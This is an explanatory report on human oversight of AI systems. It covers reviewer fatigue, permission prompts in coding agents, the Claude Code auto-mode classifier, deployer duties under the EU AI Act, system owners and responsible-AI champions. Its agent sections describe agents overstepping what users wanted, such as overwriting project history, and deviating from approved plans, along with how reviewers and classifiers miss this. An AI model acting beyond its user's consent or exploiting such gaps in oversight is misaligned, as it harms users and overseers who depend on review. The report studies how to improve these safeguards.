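The heart-sound participants saw errors often, and constantly by the end. For the hospital's clinician, only one letter in fifty contains an error, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

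One explanation comes from signal detection theory. If wrong marks are rare, most letters that look a little odd are fine, so a reviewer learns to ask for stronger evidence before she acts. She may adopt, without deciding to, the policy of changing four letters a week. That policy minimises the number of errors, which is the right aim when all errors are equally serious but not when the rare case is a cancer.

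Tiredness and habit add to the problem. A reviewer who spends all morning correctly agreeing with a system gets little practice at disagreeing. Spatola reports that in his own experiments, assistance that gave people direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time, and that people who had come to rely on it then missed even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, but it raises the possibility that a year of good performance by the tool would leave the hospital's clinicians less able to notice when it goes wrong.

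Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warned against relying on clinicians' watchfulness to keep medical AI safe. Based on their trial, Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and providers use monitoring software to look for malfunctions across many cases, so that hospitals need not depend on clinicians to notice when a tool has broken.

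### Agents that ask for permission

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses its own tools. A coding agent, for example, may read files, edit them, run commands and send the result to a shared server. It typically asks its user for permission before a step that could do damage, so the person who wants the work done is also the reviewer.

Splitting a task into steps makes errors rarer still among the requests a reviewer sees. The hospital's tool could become an agent that marks the letter, chooses a clinic, books the appointment and writes to the patient, asking for approval each time. A thousand letters a week would then produce 4,000 requests. If 20 of those steps were wrong, the clinician would see one error in every 200 requests, and her 33 hours a week would give her half a minute for each request. Frequent requests use up her attention, which is easy to overlook because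 refusing a harmless step causes only a short delay.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve prompts stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The prompts are also hard to assess properly because a user would need to know the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done and what the next step might set off. The record of all this is long and grows faster than the user can read it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing their reviewers, and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

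Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept most of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put it at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will have a 97% approval rate, so a high rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. To test whether they have, Anthropic needed to know which requests were dangerous. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more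 prompts.

The company had an interest in the result because it was testing a product meant to replace these prompts. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, where a bad command could not destroy anything of their own, and an engineer guarding her employer's customer database might well read more carefully. Even so, 13.6% is a very low catch rate for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the misses, because the testers were already letting through five out of six near the beginning. They may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve" before the session began.

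### Losing the skill to review

Mitchell and colleagues also claim that over months and years, "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation. The operator is then least prepared in the rare emergencies that the organisation kept a person there to handle. Similarly, a developer who leaves all the coding to agents would gradually lose the knowledge she needs to judge their code, and a newcomer might never acquire it.

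Their paper is a position paper and reports no new data. Some of its evidence is early, such as a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, which is quite different from missing a software fault. Research on colonoscopy is more directly relevant to skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists in Poland who had started using AI to find polyps. When these doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes during the same months may explain the drop.

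People might also adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is still running. Even so, users show some sign of adapting. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports an Anthropic study of Claude Code in which new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that these experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as modest. Experienced users may have learned when to check on the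 agent, or just come to trust it. We can't tell which from the number of interruptions, because nobody knows how many were needed.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations have people regularly do the underlying work without AI, to slow the loss of skill. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and targets that don't reward volume alone. All of these take working hours, which organisations often buy agents to save. They do not measure how much any of these steps would increase the share of errors that reviewers catch.

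### What developers do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 professional developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Much of this supervision happened before the agent started. Developers wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, though some used the default settings. They drafted plans with the agent, broke large tasks into small ones, and sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves so the agent would build on it.

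Hardly anyone watched the agent while it ran. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as a run that was taking unusually long. One developer said that redirecting an agent mid-task didn't work, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Most of the checking came at the end. Some developers were strict about code that would join a larger system, and one said that he or she read and approved every line. But reviewing someone else's code is slow, the agents produced a lot of it, and each request for a correction could change other parts of the program, which then needed another review. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

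- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed summaries and file lists for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the participant said. The review covered all the code, but it could have caught only errors that a newcomer to Go would notice. Another participant ran the same request through two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. This has the same weakness as the hospital's second check, because two agents that learned from similar material may make the same mistake.

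The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems reasonable, since the alternative is to read everything, and a good set of tests may well catch more faults than a tired reader. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip the monitoring. The same habits may not work for an organisation that leaves agents running for hours on larger jobs.

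### Fewer approvals, in better places

If reviewers have limited attention, asking them to check every action may be less safe than asking them to check only some. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Software scores the risk of each action a coding agent proposes, lets the low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a reviewer. In one version, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of all actions.

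Both figures are high because Turan chose 125 actions, most of them hard to judge. The result also follows from a fatigue curve that he assumed rather than measured in people. Anthropic's testers seem to have become worse as prompts piled up, as his model assumes, but they started with a hit rate of about 17%, whereas his reviewer starts at 100%. Fewer prompts would not have helped them much unless they had also read the remaining ones differently.

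Some evidence suggests that people read certain requests differently. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan is a natural place to stop, and it is written in ordinary language before the agent starts the work. Many of those rejections may concern the software's design rather than danger, so the figure shows that users engage with plans but not that they catch harmful ones.

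*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to approving every action. It also mentions letting the reviewer modify a proposed action, having the agent signal when it is uncertain, flagging irreversible steps, and letting the user redirect the agent mid-task. At the invented hospital, the clinician might approve the agent's rules for choosing clinics just once, let it draft letters and look up free appointments without asking, and insist on seeing any step that cancels an urgent appointment. She would get a handful of requests a day, each about something important.

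The steps that the reviewer no longer sees still need safeguards. An organisation can limit what the agent can do, for example by denying it access to other departments' records, or have software check each step. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses a classifier, a second AI model that blocks actions it rates as dangerous and lets the others run. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic reports that in the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

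The classifier works in two stages, like the hospital's pair of clinicians. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage re-examines only what the first flagged. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and that adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But adding the second stage also meant that more real problems were missed. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

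In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to shared code) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user would probably have seen the difference if she had read the permission prompt. Anthropic accepts that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

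Fewer approvals also mean that people learn of some mistakes later. A developer who approves the plan and reads the final result does not see what the agent does in between, and an agent does not always follow its plan. If it deletes something by mistake, the final review comes too late to prevent it. Fewer approvals also create a legal risk when the agent makes decisions about people, because decisions checked only by software may count as solely automated.

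An administrator, rather than individual reviewers, can settle this trade-off for the whole organisation. Claude Code's settings let the administrator impose auto mode on every user or disable it, and that choice determines which of the agent's actions a person will see.

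## Business-unit owners and the power to stop a system

Whoever chooses an AI system's settings decides how much of its work a person will see. At the invented hospital, the head of outpatients chooses them as the business-unit owner of the referral tool.

### What an owner decides

Organisations give this role many titles, such as system owner or process owner, and a title alone doesn't show whether its holder owns anything. What counts is what he may decide. An owner can:

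- approve a use, such as sorting referral letters from family doctors;
- set its limits, for example by keeping children's referrals out of the tool;
- staff the review, which at the hospital takes about 33 hours of clinicians' time a week;
- accept the risk that remains after review;
- suspend the system.

Accepting the remaining risk is the easiest of these to leave undone. Even with a second clinician checking every proposed change, about 15 wrong marks a week got through, or nearly 800 a year. To accept that risk, the head of outpatients has to know the figure, compare it with how the clinic would do without the tool, and sign his name to the result. If nobody does this, patients run the same risk without the hospital ever having decided that it is acceptable.

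The decisions also depend on each other. A manager who can suspend the tool but can't pay clinicians to do its work will rarely suspend it. One who can approve new uses but not end them can only increase the number of systems in his department. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US government agencies, similarly argues that having reviewers achieves little unless someone has the power to suspend a system, require more review and accept responsibility when things go wrong.

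The vendor's product manager decides how the tool works for every customer and can repair faults that the hospital can only report. But she doesn't know how long this hospital's patients are waiting, and she wants the hospital to renew its contract. The executive sponsor is the director who argued for buying the tool and found the money. The sponsor could cancel the contract, but may hear about the tool only four times a year. The central AI team, which performs the risk function in the three lines model, can challenge the head of outpatients and refuse to approve a new use. If it also ran the tool daily, it would be checking its own work.

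In a small organisation, one person may hold several of these roles. If the sponsor is also the owner, the person who persuaded the board to buy the system also decides whether it has failed.

### Article 26 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the AI Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems. It assigns these duties to the organisation, which is free to arrange its own staff and resources, and does not mention owners. But somebody inside the hospital has to carry out the duties, and most of them require decisions that only an owner can make.

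The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A clinician may already have the competence, but her manager has to provide the authority and support by allowing enough time for each letter, arranging cover when she is away, and backing her when she disagrees with the tool.

The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If it controls the input data, it has to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the hospital's own scanner passes only the first page of each letter to the tool, the hospital probably has to fix that itself.

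The deployer must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, where it controls them, for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months would be too short for the referral tool. A patient whose letter the tool wrongly marked as routine might wait seven months for her appointment, and by then the hospital could have deleted the record of how the letter was marked.

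The duty that most directly affects the owner is to monitor the system and, if necessary, stop it. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and, under separate duties, report the problem. The Act takes its definition of risk from product-safety law, where risk means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for a product's purpose. By that definition, 20 wrong marks in 1,000 might not require suspension, but a sudden rise to 60 could. Article 26 makes no exception for organisations that would find suspension inconvenient, but in practice the first person to judge whether there is "reason to consider" a risk is likely to be the manager whose work the suspension would disrupt.

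As of October 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, and guides written before July still give it. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records, and postponed the duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

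- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The referral tool would probably count as a medical device and fall under the later date.

Under the amended text (European Union, 2026), a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date is subject to these rules only if its design later changes significantly. A private clinic that buys a referral tool in 2027 and never has it substantially redesigned might never have to comply with Article 26 for that tool. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 26, but it added the article to the list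 of provisions on which the Commission must write guidelines.

### Dozens of owners at LVMH

A large group may have dozens of business-unit owners. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports in detail on Stanford's work at LVMH, the luxury-goods company whose subsidiaries interpreted a single AI charter in different ways. LVMH has more than 50 business units, each with its own data infrastructure, its own development process and the authority to decide which AI systems it builds and uses.

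The study ran in waves from June 2024 to May 2025. For each wave, the company picked a batch of algorithms, favouring high-risk or frequently used ones, such as product recommendation, sales forecasting and audience targeting. The researchers examined every algorithm under nine headings, including reliability, privacy, fairness and accountability. They began with interviews based on a set of questions. Midway through, they switched to asking for written answers first and following up with interviews, which let more people in more places take part. They compared the answers with internal policies, workflows and project documents.

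The researchers had no direct access to code or system data, and they did not measure whether any model was accurate or fair. The study therefore shows how governance was described in interviews and documents, and can't show whether customers were harmed. It covered only systems the group had developed itself, whereas many owners, like the head of outpatients, manage systems they bought. Five of the nine authors worked for LVMH. The paper doesn't give the number of interviews, although Stanford HAI's article mentions more than 50. The paper's conclusion refers to an assessment across more than 50 business units, but its description of the method refers to selected units.

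The team also presented the exercise to staff as learning rather than an audit, because people who feel accused become defensive. That probably made the answers more candid, but it also meant nobody had to prove them.

LVMH's charter formally applied to every unit, and each was accountable for complying with it. In practice, much of the group-level guidance was advisory. It lacked means of enforcement and enough detail to tell teams what to do. In 2024 the group was still developing a way to check compliance centrally. Units followed the guidance according to their own priorities, their experience with AI and their view of the risks. Some tested their models for fairness, while others looked only at performance. Teams had tools from the centre but were often unsure which measures mattered for a particular use.

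High-risk projects often had no single escalation path. Strategy, risk, legal and engineering staff each held part of the responsibility, and a unit might deal with a problem after launch without telling the rest of the group. LVMH's units had developed more than half of their AI systems jointly with the centre, so one owner could switch off a faulty system while another, unaware of the fault, kept using it.

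Practice appeared more consistent where the company had explicitly defined who was responsible for documentation, review or monitoring. This gives some support for writing down an owner's powers, although units that define roles may also be better run in other ways.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose, as a remedy, the ARGO (Adaptive RAI Governance) framework, whose three layers are common standards, central support and local implementation. All units would follow a core set of minimum practices whatever the level of risk, such as documenting their models and recording where data came from, and would choose other tools to suit their own uses. The group would define oversight roles both centrally and in the units, and owners would have simple channels for reporting near misses, unexpected behaviour and faults in shared systems. The central team would apply its guidelines to its own systems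 first, to give units a working example. The researchers argue that this avoids both the bottleneck of a single ethics board and the uneven safeguards of full decentralisation.

ARGO is a proposal, and the tasks it lists for business units do not include the owner's hardest decisions, which are whether to suspend a system and whether to accept the remaining risk. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also advise organisations to "prioritize visibility over control", meaning they should know where units use AI, how they evaluate it and who does so, without prescribing too much. A central team with good visibility but no control could see a unit running a faulty system and have no agreed way to stop it.

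### Owners in banks, the NHS and US agencies

Banks have had named owners for their statistical models for years. US supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, made a "model owner" ultimately accountable for a model's use and performance, within the bank's policies. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same change to the national banks that the OCC supervises. The new guidance still describes it as sound practice to specify which individuals are responsible for key activities, from development to monitoring, but its section on roles and responsibilities does not use the term "model owner".

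The new guidance also puts less pressure on banks. The supervisors expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but may still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. In July 2026, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described a joint request for information about those systems as still planned. For now, a bank that wants an owner for its AI agents has to create the role under its own general risk policies.

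The guidance's most useful idea for any organisation is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. Standing is easy to forget. A junior analyst on the hospital's central AI team may understand the tool perfectly and be independent of the head of outpatients, but the head of outpatients can still ignore her.

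The English NHS separates judging whether a system is safe from running the service. Its standard DCB0160 has required organisations that deploy health IT systems to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who knows about risk management. The officer oversees a log of ways the system could harm patients and approves the safety case, a document arguing that the system is safe enough to use. A companion standard, DCB0129, requires the manufacturer to have one too. Under these rules the head of outpatients would still staff the review and answer for the clinic's results, but he could not declare the tool safe on his own.

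US federal agencies give the power to exempt an AI system from required safeguards to someone outside the unit that uses it. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt them and required agencies to stop using systems that do not comply. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice in writing, for instance if it would unacceptably impede critical operations. A benefits manager who wanted a waiver to avoid a backlog would therefore have to persuade the chief AI officer, who does not run the programme.

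| Setting | Who answers for the system in use | Who can get in that person's way | Force of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, 2011 guidance | The model owner | Independent validators | Withdrawn in April 2026 |
| US banks, 2026 guidance | Whoever the bank names | Experts with the standing to force a change | None by itself |
| English NHS | The deploying organisation's management | The clinical safety officer | A mandatory standard |
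| US federal agencies | The agency's own officials | The chief AI officer, who decides on waivers | Binding on agencies |

Business units may not follow a rule even when it is binding. LVMH's charter formally applied to every unit, but adoption varied widely. The FedScoop piece calls for designated officials who can override or suspend government systems, but it gives no figures on how many agencies have such officials or how often they act. To check whether one of these roles works, an auditor could start by asking for a case in which its holder stopped a system.

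### The owner's conflict of interest

The head of outpatients benefits from the tool every day it runs. It saves his clinicians' time and keeps the queue short, and his superiors judge him partly on waiting times. If he suspends it, he has to find more staff, explain the backlog and admit that something he approved has gone wrong. If he leaves it on, most of the harm falls on the patients whose letters it marks wrongly.

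He would also see a backlog in his weekly counts by Friday, whereas a missed cancer might not come to light until months later, when the patient reached a clinic. Even then, nobody might connect it with the tool.

This can affect even an honest owner. SR 11-7 warned banks that model users are less likely to challenge results that favour them and may take good results as a sign that the risk is low. The 2026 guidance still says that business managers may question a model, particularly when its results are unexpected, but its section on using models omits that warning. (It does mention conflicts of interest, with the example of developers and validators whose incentives differ.) A tool that keeps the referral queue short gives its owner few unpleasant surprises, so he has little reason to look into it.

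Managers can reasonably object to giving the decision to stop a tool to someone with less to gain, such as the central AI team, because only the owner knows the work. The head of outpatients knows which practices write tersely, which clinics could absorb more patients and who is on leave next week. An outsider might leave a faulty tool running because the totals looked normal, or stop it when stopping would do more harm than the fault. The Federal Reserve likewise values the business context that a model's users can supply. A manager who can't stop the tool may also come to see its faults as someone else's problem and no longer look for them.

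### When stopping the tool creates a backlog

Suppose an update from the provider makes the tool worse at recognising urgent cases. About 100 of the hospital's 1,000 weekly letters are urgent, and the tool now marks 30 of those as routine. The clinicians catch 60% of these errors, so 12 urgent patients a week join the routine queue, where they may wait for months.

The head of outpatients considers switching the tool off. A clinician needs two minutes to check a mark but five to read a letter and decide from scratch, so without the tool the clinic's 33 hours a week would cover only 400 letters and leave the other 600 unread. After four weeks, 2,400 letters would be unread, about 240 of them urgent. The faulty tool would have misdirected 48 urgent patients in the same time. The two groups are hard to compare, because most of the 240 would wait for weeks rather than months. Still, he could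 reasonably argue that suspension would hurt more people than it helped.

That argument takes the clinic's hours as fixed. Reading every letter by hand would need about 83 hours a week, 50 more than the clinic has now. If the hospital covered those hours by paying for overtime or borrowing clinicians from other departments, no backlog would form. The extra staff time would come out of the head of outpatients' budget, so he has an incentive to leave that option out and present the decision as a choice between two groups of patients, perhaps without noticing. A central AI team that relied on his figures might well agree with him.

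His knowledge is most valuable when the fault is narrow. If the tool goes wrong mainly on the 40 letters a week from one terse practice, he can take those letters out and let the tool keep handling the rest. Reading them by hand takes three extra minutes each, or two hours a week. A central team that didn't know where the errors came from would have to choose between stopping the tool for everybody and doing nothing.

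The example therefore supports letting the owner restrict or suspend the tool at once, without asking permission, but the medical director or the central AI team should be able to do so too. The hospital could also agree in advance, when nobody is worrying about a backlog, on an error level at which it will switch the tool off. If a central budget paid for the replacement hours, suspension would cost the outpatient department much less. After a suspension, someone other than the head of outpatients could decide when the tool was fit to return, since he would be under the most pressure to bring it back early.

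If the tool misdirected 60 urgent patients a week instead of 12, it would misdirect 240 in the same four weeks, and those patients would face the longer wait. The head of outpatients should then switch it off even if he could find no extra staff.

Stopping the tool can also become harder while it is working well. The hospital may cut clinicians' posts because the tool saves their time, and those who remain may become slower at reading letters unaided. At eight minutes a letter, the clinic would need 133 hours a week without the tool, 100 more than it has. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, the head of outpatients would still have the power to suspend the tool, because an option can be real even if it is unattractive. But each post the hospital cut would make him less likely to use that power, and he may have proposed the cuts himself when he argued for the tool.

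## Embedded champions and what they can change

At the invented hospital, the head of outpatients proposed cutting clinicians' posts, which would make the referral tool harder to stop, and he may not want to hear that the tool is going wrong. The nurse who serves as champion is best placed to tell him, because she works beside the clinicians who review the letters and nobody judges her on waiting times. But she can't suspend the tool or give anyone more time to check it, so she can only change something by getting other people to act.

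### The champion and three similar roles

The nurse's aim of responsible AI use can conflict with an adoption champion's aim of getting colleagues to use AI more. If the clinicians start reading every letter in full before they look at the tool's mark, the nurse will be pleased, but an adoption champion will see the clinic losing the time it bought the tool to save. One person can do both jobs, and somebody who uses a tool a lot may be good at explaining where it fails. But if that person's manager only counts how many colleagues use the tool, she will probably spend her time getting more of them to use it.

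A full-time ethics specialist promotes responsible AI, usually from a central team. She knows more about AI than the nurse but less about the clinic, and she depends on the organisation to keep paying for her post. A champion who could suspend the tool, as the head of outpatients can, would in effect be a business-unit owner.

Researchers often blur these roles. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) use "champion" both for people who promote responsible AI on their own initiative and for people trained and appointed by their employer to do so. At the company they observed, the champions were a central governance team. Much of the other evidence also comes from specialists, so it applies to the nurse only indirectly.

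### Two company networks

Microsoft says its Responsible AI Champs are there to put company-wide rules into practice and to escalate uses of AI that raise doubts about the company's principles. They also raise awareness of those principles, help teams follow the prescribed practices throughout a product's life, advise leaders on the benefits of responsible development and the potential harms of AI, and recruit more supporters. Microsoft expects all employees, not just Champs, to escalate sensitive uses, and to contact a Champ when they need guidance.

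GitLab has a champion in each sub-team who mainly promotes AI adoption. In an example from its handbook, a champion notices that her teammates spend about six hours a week reformatting the same kind of customer email. She tells the senior manager who sets the function's AI priorities. An engineer helps build a tool for the job, the champion tries it on real work and catches a problem with its tone, and soon everyone in the function has it.

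She notices a problem because she is close to the work, takes it to someone who can act, and finds a fault that the engineer missed, all of which the hospital would want from its nurse. But she looks for a different kind of problem. The handbook names the largest risk of this kind of decentralised model as "every function quietly rebuilding the same capability", which wastes effort rather than putting anyone in danger.

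GitLab's champions can also report bugs and security issues, but they normally take problems to the manager responsible for improving the function's business results. A champion who suspected that a popular tool was making mistakes might have to raise the problem first with someone who was relying on that tool.

### How a champion is meant to work

To spot a risk early, a champion needs time and access to records. GitLab allows champions 5 to 10% of their time, or two to four hours of a 40-hour week. In two hours, the nurse could check 24 randomly chosen letters at five minutes each. If 2% of the marks were wrong, she would more often than not find no errors.

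She would do better to look at the marks that clinicians have changed. In the earlier example, clinicians changed 61 marks a week, rightly or wrongly, and the nurse could sort these by family practice in about two hours. A practice that sends 40 of the 1,000 letters should account for two or three of the changes. If it accounts for nine, she has reason to ask why, perhaps long before a patient complains. But the changed marks don't include the errors that clinicians missed. To learn about those, she needs colleagues who will admit what they skip when they are busy.

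She also has to turn the central AI team's rules into specific instructions. The team writes for every department, so its rules tend to be general. A reminder to watch for automation bias doesn't help a clinician decide what to do with the eightieth letter. The nurse might change it to "read both pages before you look at the mark".

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, describe this kind of translation at a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, drew 14 requirements from the EU AI Act and took them to the developers in a workshop. Small groups wrote down what they already did about each requirement and proposed ways to meet it, then everyone ranked the proposals together. Developers favoured requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, and saw those that mainly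 helped somebody else verify their work as box-ticking. The workshop may have gone more smoothly than most would, because the company's products were not high-risk under the Act and one of the two researchers ran the process they were studying.

For this step, the nurse needs training in the rules and someone on the central team to check her version of them. Otherwise, each department may interpret the rules in its own way, as LVMH's subsidiaries did with their charter.

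When the hospital considers a new use of AI, it has to assess what could go wrong. The head of outpatients could fill in the form alone in an afternoon, but the nurse might add that the tool reads only the first page, that some practices write very little, and that patients with little English are less likely to phone when no appointment arrives. To contribute this, she needs to understand the form's questions and see the provider's test results. The hospital also needs to invite her before it signs the contract, because afterwards she can do little more than describe the problems.

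Eventually the nurse will find a problem that her colleagues can't fix and will have to escalate it to the head of outpatients, who may have good or bad reasons to wait. In the earlier example of a faulty update, a four-week delay meant that 48 urgent patients were misdirected. She therefore needs a way to go past him to the central AI team or the medical director, and an agreement on how soon somebody will answer. She also needs protection, because the hospital relies on her for early warnings. He probably has a say in her appraisal and her next post, so without protection she has good reason to keep quiet.

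### Colleagues who think it doesn't concern them

All this assumes that colleagues will listen. Nahar and colleagues set out to improve one technology organisation's templates and checklists for responsible AI, and found that its data scientists largely ignored the existing ones. Between April and November 2023, the researchers observed 15 meetings and working sessions, totalling about 22 hours, and interviewed five people. The governance team was doing most of what a good champion should, explaining the aims, coaching people through the training, checking on their progress and answering their questions.

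This had little effect. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One data scientist filled in the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates afterwards, to show clients that it had complied. A data scientist whom the researchers asked about possible concerns immediately answered that the project had none.

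This was a single organisation, and the people doing the persuading came from outside the project teams. The teams might have listened more to one of their own members. Still, the case is evidence against the hope that people will take responsible AI seriously once somebody friendly explains it well enough.

The researchers suspected that familiar news stories were part of the problem, because data scientists had heard so much about racial and gender bias that they thought responsible AI was about nothing else and saw no connection with their own projects. The researchers therefore built a tool that uses a language model to invent stories about harm from the user's own system. They wanted each story to be concrete, severe, surprising and relevant, and the set to be varied. In one story, a maintenance system learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its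 repairs, until the lift breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it.

They tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI. Each person looked for possible harms in their own project, first without stories and then with two stories and a different fairness goal. Some people got the vivid stories, while others got plainer ones of similar length that a language model had written from a simple prompt.

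| Stories in the second task | Average minutes, first task (no stories) | Average minutes, second task | Average number of new categories of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| Vivid | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 |

People with the vivid stories spent twice as long on the second task as those with the plain ones, and came up with more than four times as many new categories of harm. The paper's introduction gives the increase in time as tenfold, which these figures don't support. One participant, who worked on code generation, had dismissed the subject and thought the first stories implausible, but then conceded that the system could be biased towards English.

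The researchers sorted the participants into types that a champion may find useful. Only two openly rejected responsible AI. Six said it mattered but did little about it, seven went along with it because their employers required it, and nine knew very little about it. The remaining five were already champions, and the type of story made no substantial difference to the harms they found.

Participants may have spent more time because they were confused as well as because they were interested, and they were thinking aloud in front of a researcher. The study counted harms that people could imagine, but did not check whether those harms were likely or whether anybody went on to prevent them. When the researchers wrote to 25 participants two months later, nine replied. The six respondents who had seen vivid stories mostly described specific changes, such as stricter checks on training data, but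 people who had changed something were probably more likely to reply.

The nurse may have an advantage over the language model because she can tell true stories. Her colleagues would find it hard to dismiss the story of a patient from their own clinic who waited months because the weight loss was mentioned on page two. The hospital would have to tell her about such cases and let her repeat them with the patient's details removed. Managers who want to keep their failures quiet may not like this.

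### Persuading people who can say no

A colleague may agree with a champion but not be free to do what she asks. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The ethics staff generally found product teams agreeable, but ran into trouble when a change would delay a launch or lower a metric the company rewarded. They usually had no authority to insist, so they looked for allies and worked out who had influence on each team. One of them rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help people make a better product.

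This approach produced uneven results. The ethics staff worked closely with teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, so much of their help may have gone to the people who needed it least. One director told the researchers he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although his products relied heavily on automation and academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

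Engineers who did agree to test for fairness often asked what score they had to reach, and frequently no law or standard set one. The nurse will face the same question when a clinician asks how many wrong marks are too many. She can answer only if the head of outpatients has decided how much risk he accepts. Reorganisations were another obstacle because they broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

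The people who raised problems also took a personal risk. One man who had started his company's work on AI ethics left because he expected to find a serious fault around the time of a launch and have no protection if he spoke up. Many interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised groups felt this pressure more. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people, but many declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the interviews may leave out some of the worst cases.

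A part-time champion is a little safer in one respect, because she keeps her ordinary job if the organisation abolishes the role. But she may have to contradict her own manager.

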